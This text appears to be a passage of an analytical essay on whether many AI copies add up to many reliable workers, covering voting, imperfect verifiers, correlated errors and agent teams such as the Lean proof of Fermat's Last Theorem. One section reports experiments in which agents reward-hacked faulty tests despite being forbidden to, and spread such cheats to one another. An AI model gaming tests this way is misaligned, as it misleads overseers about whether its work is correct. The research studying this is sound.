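When five copies vote and each is right 70% of the time, a 5–0 result is right 98.6% of the time, but a 3–2 result is right only 70% of the time, no better than asking one copy. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a panel of 14 advisers with the same 70% accuracy is right 94% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when it splits 8–6.

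With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more. But *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) points out that when there are very many possible answers, hardly any two voters agree. Two copies will almost never write the same research plan, for example, so someone has to decide which plans count as the same before counting votes.

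Voting can make a right answer less likely on most questions even while it raises the average score. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and drew 64 answers to each. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. The average score still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger. High agreement was also unreliable as a sign of correctness. On the questions where the weaker model's answers agreed most, its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time. Stronger models would get many of these questions right, but they will presumably show the same pattern on questions at the limit of their own ability.

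Choosing a right answer from many attempts can be much harder than producing one. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on the mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the share with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried to pick the answer by voting or with a second model trained to score answers, but the best of these methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

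### When the verifier makes mistakes

Most verifiers are neither perfect nor useless. Let s be the share of correct work that a verifier accepts and f the share of wrong work that it accepts. Accepted work is then right with probability

ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f]

Take p = 0.3, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Out of 100 attempts, 30 are right and the verifier accepts 27 of them. It also accepts 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so 27 of the 34 accepted results are right, or 79%. Retrying doesn't change this proportion, because a new attempt comes from the same mixture as the rejected one. By Iyengar's formula, the chance of ending up with a correct result after k attempts is

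0.79 × (1 − 0.66^k)

That gives 27% for one attempt, 69% for five and 78% for ten. Going from ten attempts to a million would add about one percentage point. For 99% of accepted work to be right, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 0.4% of wrong work.

The ceiling is much lower for hard tasks. With the same verifier and a p of 0.01, only 8% of accepted work is right. A result that first passes on the hundredth attempt therefore deserves suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that, in practice, the more attempts a model needed before one passed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong.

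*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as "Inference Scaling fLaws", demonstrated the ceiling on short programming tasks. The researchers used each task's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set of tests to determine whether a program was correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o.

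They also assigned a penalty to each false acceptance, such as a hidden bug that reaches customers. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if attempts were free, and sometimes zero. This is partly because tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and most results that pass the checks on those tasks are wrong. In the example with 27 right and 7 wrong results, the accepted work has no net value once the penalty for a false acceptance reaches about 3.9 times the gain from a success.

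Newer work shows that f depends on which model is being checked. Iyengar found that the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so its programs that pass are still more likely to be right. A developer who replaces the copies with better ones has to measure f again.

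*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly the gain from repeated attempts disappears as a verifier gets worse. A small model solved 21% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt. Choosing among 32 attempts raised this to 77% with a perfect verifier and 46% with a majority vote. When the researchers reversed a random tenth of the verifier's verdicts, the score fell from 77% to 53%, and with half reversed it fell to 21%. The formula for accepted work predicts 70% with a tenth reversed. We would expect this shortfall if the average again includes problems that the model hardly ever solves.

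Verifiers can also do harm by rejecting good work. In one of Iyengar's tests, an AI judge screened a single attempt at each of several hundred software problems. The share solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge threw out correct repairs and there was no second attempt to use instead.

One remedy is to add a second check and accept only work that passes both. If the two checks make independent mistakes, s falls to 0.81 and f to 0.01, and 97% of accepted work is right. That independence is doubtful for AI judges, since a wrong answer that fools one often fools the next.

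### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive use of voting so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The experiment used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and every move had to be right. An agent working alone that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

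The researchers split the task as finely as they could, into one move per call to the model. The model received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. It saw no other history, so a confused passage could not mislead later calls the way earlier mistakes did in the running-sum experiments.

Several calls then voted on each move, and the system accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has only one rival, its chance of winning is given by the margin formula above, with d equal to the required lead. Raising that chance to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect run:

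| Accuracy per move | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The third component was a filter that discarded replies in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Long replies tended to contain confused, circular reasoning, and about one in ten was wrong, compared with around one in a thousand short ones. The filter barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

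The system solved the puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. The hardest move took 18 votes because the model repeatedly read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

Voting took surprisingly few calls. The average number of votes per move is roughly the required lead divided by (2p − 1), which gives about three calls per move, or a little over three million in total. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move. If each copy had made a long series of decisions before each vote, the copies would rarely have matched exactly, and the computation needed to reach agreement would have grown exponentially with the length of the series. The votes on one move can run at the same time, but the moves have to follow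 one another, so a million copies could not have finished much sooner than a handful.

Getting a million steps right is well worth a threefold reduction in q, and it answers the simplest version of the compounding objection. But the Towers of Hanoi is an unusually favorable case. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, every step was about equally easy, the whole situation fit in a short list, and any two answers were either identical or different. An ordinary computer program can also solve the puzzle, though Meyerson and colleagues reply that they were testing the method and did not need the solution. They distinguish execution from insight and claim success only at execution. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own summary, likewise describes the system as following a known plan and leaves creative reasoning for later. In a first experiment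 on multiplication, a version that divided up the problem itself got every five-digit product right and 95% of six-digit ones.

Voting can fail when a few steps are hard, as a second puzzle shows. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used the same splitting into single moves, the same lead of three votes and again put the strategy in the prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. The 13-piece version has only 195 moves, and most were nearly free of errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, so voting reliably chose the wrong move. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks.

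Pushkin and Abbé overcame some of these hard moves by giving the copies more context. When votes disagreed, the copies predicted eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system combined the predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. The result suggests that each piece of work should be somewhat larger than a single step, and that finding the best size takes experiment.

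### Work that is cheap to check and work that is not

Formal proofs are the easiest kind of work to check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only proofs that follow from the stated assumptions, so f is essentially zero, and checking a proof takes little work compared with finding it. Someone still has to make sure the formal statement means what they intended. If it does, wrong attempts waste computing power but do no other harm.

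Software tests are nearly as easy to run but much less dependable. They cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and some are faulty. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results on the same program. In a set of 122 competition problems, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

For reports and longer records of work, the usual verifier is another AI model. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models could judge whether a piece of work met one stated requirement. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on requirements the work met and its accuracy on requirements it did not meet. The best scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding sessions, about the same as human checkers' 94.5% and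 90.5%. If a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of requirement, a score of 89.4% corresponds to an s of 0.89 and an f of 0.11, almost the same values as in the worked example with the 79% ceiling.

Those scores apply only to clear requirements, because Peng and colleagues had removed any that depended on taste or on missing information. Even so, labelling the remaining 2,458 took about 500 hours of skilled work, or 12 minutes each. Checking whether a report cites its sources properly is also much easier than judging whether the report was needed.

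*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, describes having one model attack another's results. The attacking model raised false alarms that a person had to sort through, and claims that survived were still unproven, since both models might share the same faulty assumption. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and discovery, argues that once checking takes much more effort than generating ideas, checking limits the pace of discovery. It adds that false results can be accepted as knowledge and influence what the system produces next.

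Strategy, taste and the choice of a research direction are harder still. The result of a decision may take years to appear, and nobody can rerun those years with a different choice. Even deciding how to divide copies between attempts and checks requires known answers. Iyengar's method comes within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division, but it first needs a trial run, usually with 32 attempts per task, with every attempt marked right or wrong.

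### How many copies one reliable worker costs

Let c be the cost of checking an attempt, as a multiple of the cost of making it. The number of copies needed for the output of one copy that always succeeds is then

(1 + c) ÷ ps

This counts only correct results, and wrong ones may still pass. The table uses a standard of about 99% correct and assumes that errors are independent. For the three rows with retries, it also assumes that p is 0.3 and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct work, except for the proof checker, which accepts all of it.

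| Kind of work | Method | Copies per reliable worker |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Retries with a proof checker | 3.3 |
| Software with tests that pass only 0.4% of wrong programs | Retries with tests | 3.7 |
| A known procedure of a million steps, each 99% accurate | Votes with a lead of four | 4.1 |
| Reports with clearly stated requirements | Retries with three AI checks in a row, each passing 10% of wrong work | 5 to 12 |
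| Yes-or-no judgments that a copy gets right 70% of the time | Votes with a lead of six | 15 |
| Strategy, taste and research direction | No dependable check | No known number |

The range for reports covers checks that cost from a tenth as much as the work to the same amount. If copies work at human speed, Karnofsky's 300 million would amount to about 90 million reliable workers on formal proofs and 20 million on the yes-or-no judgments. Faster copies would raise both numbers in proportion. If the cost of a given level of AI performance kept falling 13-fold a year, the savings would offset even the highest of these costs in little more than a year, so unreliability lowers headcount only modestly for work with a good check.

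For the last row, the usual solution is for a person to check the work. If a reviewer needs half an hour to judge a plan and three plans in ten are good, each good plan takes 100 minutes of human time, no matter how many copies write plans. A company can accept that, but copies working against people would have to judge the plans themselves.

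## Discounting for mistakes that copies share

The costs per reliable worker in the last table are based on the assumption that copies make mistakes independently. Copies of one model mostly don't, because they have the same weights, and so the same training and the same gaps in their knowledge. Whatever misleads one copy is likely to mislead others, and may mislead the copy that checks their work.

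### Slips and misconceptions

Voting removes random slips, which a copy makes on only some attempts. A copy makes systematic errors nearly every time, so most of the voters are wrong and voting can't remove them.

Suppose a copy answers a hundred yes-or-no questions. On 80 of them it has a 95% chance of being right. On the other 20 it has a misconception and only a 10% chance of being right. One copy gets 78 right on average, and a vote among a thousand copies gets 80. The vote corrects the occasional slips on the 80 questions, but it gets all of the other 20 wrong, including the two that a single copy would, on average, have got right by luck.

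The size of the majority is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. About 900 copies agree on the wrong answer to each of the 20 bad questions, while about 950 agree on the right answer to each of the others. The margin formula for independent votes implies that a mistake is practically impossible with a lead of 800.

### The effective number of copies

The effective number of copies measures how much a group loses in this way. Score each mistake as 1 and each right answer as 0. Let v be the variance of one copy's score and r the correlation between the scores of any two copies. The average of n scores then has the variance

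[nv + n(n − 1)rv] ÷ n² = v[1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

The first term in the brackets comes from the n copies and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out. The average of m independent copies would have a variance of v ÷ m. If the two variances are equal,

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

If r is 0.2, a thousand copies are worth 4.98 independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so even a million copies are worth only about five.

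| Correlation r | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last row is the hundred-question example, where r works out at about 0.67.

The formula describes how precise an average is, which is not quite the same as how often a majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, points out that correlations between pairs of voters do not determine the accuracy of a vote among three. In that study, though, the two measures largely agreed. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made three voters worth 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the voters had been independent.

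More important for the headcount argument, the formula applies only to copies working on the same question. A thousand copies translating a thousand different documents still produce a thousand translations, though all of them may share the same flaw. The discount therefore applies to copies assigned to voting and checking, and does not mean that a million copies amount to five workers.

### Programs that fail together

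Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. They hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections justified launching an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

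Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. A pair of programs, one from each university, failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected by chance.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Some students, for example, forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting between programs may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless.

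*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applied the same statistical test to 48 programs by AI coding agents, again with a million inputs. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, a better record than the students', but the other programs' failures were not independent either. Programs that failed on the same inputs often came from different agents and used different programming languages.

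### The same wrong answers from different models

Correlation should be strongest when a single model answers the same question repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven small open models judge ten times whether an answer to a reasoning problem matched the reference answer. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Agents may repeat themselves less on longer tasks, since GPT-5's results varied on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

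Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this, because two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error, and that would happen most often to the best models.

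Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

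The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Differences in question difficulty did not seem to explain this. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes than those of 2025, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

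Similarity also affects how models grade one another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without a key, and the judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher, 51% to 41%, on a multiple-choice version of the questions. But models are not always worst at checking their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of finding errors in advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 caught more of its own errors than of Gemini's. Gemini's errors may therefore have been harder to find.

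Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72% of the time, hardly more than its best member, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

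Bigger panels hardly help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on Kohli's three kinds of language task and still found only about two effective votes. These are all classification tasks, though one practical example gave a similar result. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to sort software packages by their relevance to cryptography, and estimated that their votes were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

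Questions in strategy and research often have no right answer to vote on, and a thousand copies may all propose the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

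Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that such scores exaggerate the problem. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because any two answers to the same request share a lot. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Neither study measured how alike people's answers would be.

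But the range can be narrow even in the critics' data. They asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, and there were only 37 different comparisons in total. Someone who hires 750 copies to brainstorm should expect far fewer than 750 ideas.

### Mistakes that pass from copy to copy

Copies can also pick up bad habits from one another, even if they would have behaved differently alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were forbidden to work around the tests and told to report any task they could not complete. Reward hacking here meant writing code that passed the faulty test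 anyway.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheat in every network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the others.

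These results depend heavily on the model. About 16,000 of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that honest code could not pass. Ordinary mistakes may spread less easily, because copying them brings no reward.

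The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside such experiments in which unwanted behavior seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. It is unclear how much the board contributed, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

The correlation r therefore depends on what the copies have read as well as on the model. A thousand copies are worth 91 independent checkers if r is 0.01 when they start work, but only five if reading one another's work raises r to 0.2.

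Fresh starts and warnings help limit cheating. When a new agent took over with only the notes of one that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated 39% of the time, not much above the 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen an empty record. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheat when nobody objected, but only two did so after two honest agents had posted warnings. An organization of copies could therefore keep its checkers away from the workers' discussions, though the checkers would then have less context.

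### Making the checkers less alike

Mixing models from different developers did little to reduce shared mistakes in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini at 0.60, came from different companies. Choosing models for their differences works better. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members that duplicated the others with weaker models that made different mistakes. The panels' diversity rose by 25–56% on their measure, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

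Varying the prompt is easier, but rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels left Kohli's nine judges with about 2.2 effective votes. Having them reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.9. Prompting did increase variety in Schaeffer's open-ended tasks, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) warns that programs can look different and still fail on the same inputs.

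Giving copies different information seems more promising. In Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle, copies got past some of the moves on which voting had failed by looking ahead from two different positions.

A developer could also train copies differently from one another. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker, specialized ones, the stronger models gained most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. This suggests that differences in knowledge are useful, but it doesn't show how to produce them on purpose. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation among nine judges from 0.39 to about 0.20 would raise their effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. However, the headcount argument relies on paying for training once and copying the result, and a developer would have to pay some of that expense again for every separately trained model.

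Checks from outside the model help far more, because their mistakes have different causes. In the earlier verifier example, a second independent check raised the share of accepted work that was right from 79% to 97%. Suppose instead that both checks are copies of one AI model, that each accepts 10% of wrong work, and that 4% of wrong work fools every copy. The correlation between two copies' errors on wrong work is then about 0.38, close to Kohli's average. Two checks now reach only 89%, and a third adds nothing, because it never catches the shared 4% but still rejects some good work. The three AI checks in the earlier table would therefore fall well short of its 99% standard for reports.

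If the second check is a software test with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, the figure returns to 97%. Whether the mistakes are unrelated depends on where the test comes from. A copy that has misread the specification may write a wrong program and then a wrong test that the program passes. Proof checkers largely avoid this problem because they do not rely on the model's judgment, but a copy may still misstate what it was supposed to prove.

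### People share mistakes too

A defender of the headcount argument can point out that people share mistakes too. Among Knight and Leveson's programmers, the one with the most experience of such software made several of the same mistakes as the others. Scientists learn from the same textbooks and employees absorb their firm's assumptions, yet both groups still get a great deal done.

This is a good reply because it changes the standard of comparison. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters on the items the nine models judged. That implies correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 and a limit of about 6 to 12 effective votes for a crowd of any size, compared with 2.6 to 3.0 for the AI panels. By this measure, AI judges are two to five times worse than people, a much smaller handicap than a comparison with perfectly independent voters would suggest. Even this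 may overstate the handicap, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people gave, so a mistake shared by most people would not count as a mistake.

Scientists and firms also test their ideas rather than relying mainly on how many people agree with them. An experiment can fail however many colleagues expected it to work, and customers can reject a product that the whole company liked. Copies can use such tests too, where results come quickly and failure is tolerable. They can less easily replace a rival laboratory or a new recruit from another field, who looks for mistakes with different training and motives. But unlike a university with its graduates, a developer may be able to correct a misconception that all the copies share with a single round of retraining, once somebody has found it.

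## Dividing the work so that weak skills matter less

A firm can do things that none of its employees could do alone, because it gives each of them only part of the work. Agents can be organized in much the same way. Splitting a month-long project into short jobs may mean that no copy has to attempt the whole project, though it doesn't make any copy better at projects of that length.

### How a team of agents works

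In most teams, a planner splits the job, workers take a part each, and reviewers, which may be other agents or software tests, accept or reject the results. A copy keeps nothing once its session ends, so the team needs a shared record, such as a database of what is finished, who is working on what and which approaches have failed.

Somebody has to decide how finely to split the job. Take one that would take a person 48 hours, and agents with a 12-hour half-life and a constant risk of failure. Suppose that every attempt at a piece starts with an hour of reading in, that a perfect check follows each piece, and that agents redo the pieces that fail. With pieces of s hours, the total work in hours is

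(48 ÷ s) × (s + 1) × 2^((s + 1) ÷ 12)

The first factor is the number of pieces, the second is the length of one attempt, and the third is the average number of attempts per piece.

| Size of each piece | Number of pieces | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 1 | 831 hours |
| 12 hours | 4 | 110 hours |
| 4 hours | 12 | 80 hours |
| 1 hour | 48 | 108 hours |
| 15 minutes | 192 | 258 hours |

Pieces of work that are too large fail too often, and a manager can recognize them because they keep coming back wrong. With pieces that are too small, agents spend most of their time reading background material, exchanging messages and rereading. They may also lack the context for a hard step, as happened in the Checkers Jumping puzzle. The best size here is a little under four hours. It grows roughly with the square root of the agents' half-life, so better agents should get larger pieces.

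Agents can follow a central planner or work independently. A central planner keeps track of the whole job and can check each result before anyone builds on it, but a bad plan spoils everyone's work and a slow planner leaves workers idle. Independent agents never wait for instructions, but they tend to duplicate work, and nothing stops one agent's mistake from reaching the final result. Agents can also coordinate as equals. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a well-defined request and response, but struggle when they have to deal with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

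People can help at the start by defining the goal, during the work when something looks doubtful, or at the end by judging the result. Help at the start takes little effort, but nobody can foresee every question. Help during the work saves many tasks that would otherwise fail, judging by OpenAI's records, but a few people cannot keep up with questions from thousands of agents. A person who looks only at the end may find that the agents have solved the wrong problem.

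### When a team beats a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents, using nine models, up to GPT-5, on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents whose results were simply joined, workers under a central agent, peers who debated, and a hybrid with both a central agent and messages between peers. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so each agent in a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

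| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On the sixth benchmark, command-line work, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent and centrally controlled ones did 19% worse.

The financial tasks were easy to divide because one agent could read regulatory filings while others looked into different parts of the question. A central agent then combined their findings, which raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. The same approach did not suit crafting tasks in the game. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centrally controlled team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could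 already see, so only the third agent had necessary work. The messages between them used up the budget.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centrally controlled ones 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The researchers' statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores.

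Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Current models are above that level on many benchmarks, but teams may still be useful for larger jobs. Benchmark tasks are usually small enough for one agent to finish, and the case for a team is strongest when the job is too large for one agent. The comparison also gave teams and single agents equal budgets. That is the right way to work out what each copy contributes, but someone with a million spare copies can use a team even if it is wasteful.

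Larger teams take more effort to coordinate. *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing programmers, is known for warning that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found something similar when agents built web applications. Tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose with larger teams. This measures token use, not the quality of the work, and the best team size for one kind of job may be far too small for another.

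Cemri and colleagues (2025) annotated more than 1,600 records of teams of AI agents at work, taken from seven popular software frameworks, and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three groups of these failures. Some come from the design of the team, such as an ambiguous specification or unclear roles. Others arise between agents, when communication breaks down or two agents work from different versions of the facts. In the third group, nobody checks the output properly.

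Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in an early version of the study, which covered 150 tasks, modest reorganization with clearer roles and better orchestration did not solve the problem either.

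Later work mostly supports this. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites findings that agents in a debate can talk a correct minority out of its view, and that one agent with the same tools and information often matches a team at much lower cost. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) allows several labels for each failure because the causes interact, so fixing one may not be enough for the task to succeed. Still, most of this research used small jobs and standard frameworks, and the largest projects of 2026 went much better.

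### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but until 2026 nobody had written out a complete version that a computer could check. In September, Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents had written one in Lean the previous month, taking 11 days and using about six billion output tokens.

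The first attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated work. A better shared record rescued the project. The agents moved to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that keeps a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement, and others could look up which pieces were ready for work. Each proof had its own file, so agents did not overwrite one another's work.

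Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the last evening, though, one agent objected to a lemma that another had mistakenly approved. The agent that had approved it rechecked its argument, found that it had canceled a term on the wrong side, and decided to post a correction.

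People wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, occasionally set priorities, such as telling the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. Afterwards the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and two independent checking tools accepted the result.

The proof is correct but poorly engineered. Claude, assessing it at Anthropic's request, found that about two in five theorem statements repeated one from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appeared in over 300 files. Upgrading Lean and its library required individual repairs to 19% of the proof files. The files had no comments, and many famous theorems appeared only in the restricted form this proof needed. A mathematician who wanted to build on the work would have to redo much of it.

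In November, Anthropic did this again with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much simpler arrangement, without Prove2Me or anyone steering the agents. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the earlier run, and produced a proof a seventh as long.

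This is evidence against the gloomier reading of Cemri and colleagues, since a better model needed less organization from outside. But the agents had a considerable head start. Anthropic gave them the job already divided at the highest level, as a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. It also gave them the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

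The run also shows why counting copies is a risky way to count workers. Its agents wrote about two billion tokens over 28,700 agent-hours, or about 70,000 tokens per agent per hour. If the first run had 50 agents, each wrote about 450,000 tokens per hour, more than six times as many. Some of the gap may come from time spent waiting for Lean, but it would also arise if many of the 999 helpers often had nothing useful to do. The output tokens would cost only about $80,000 at the list price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though input tokens would add to that.

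### The enormous theorem

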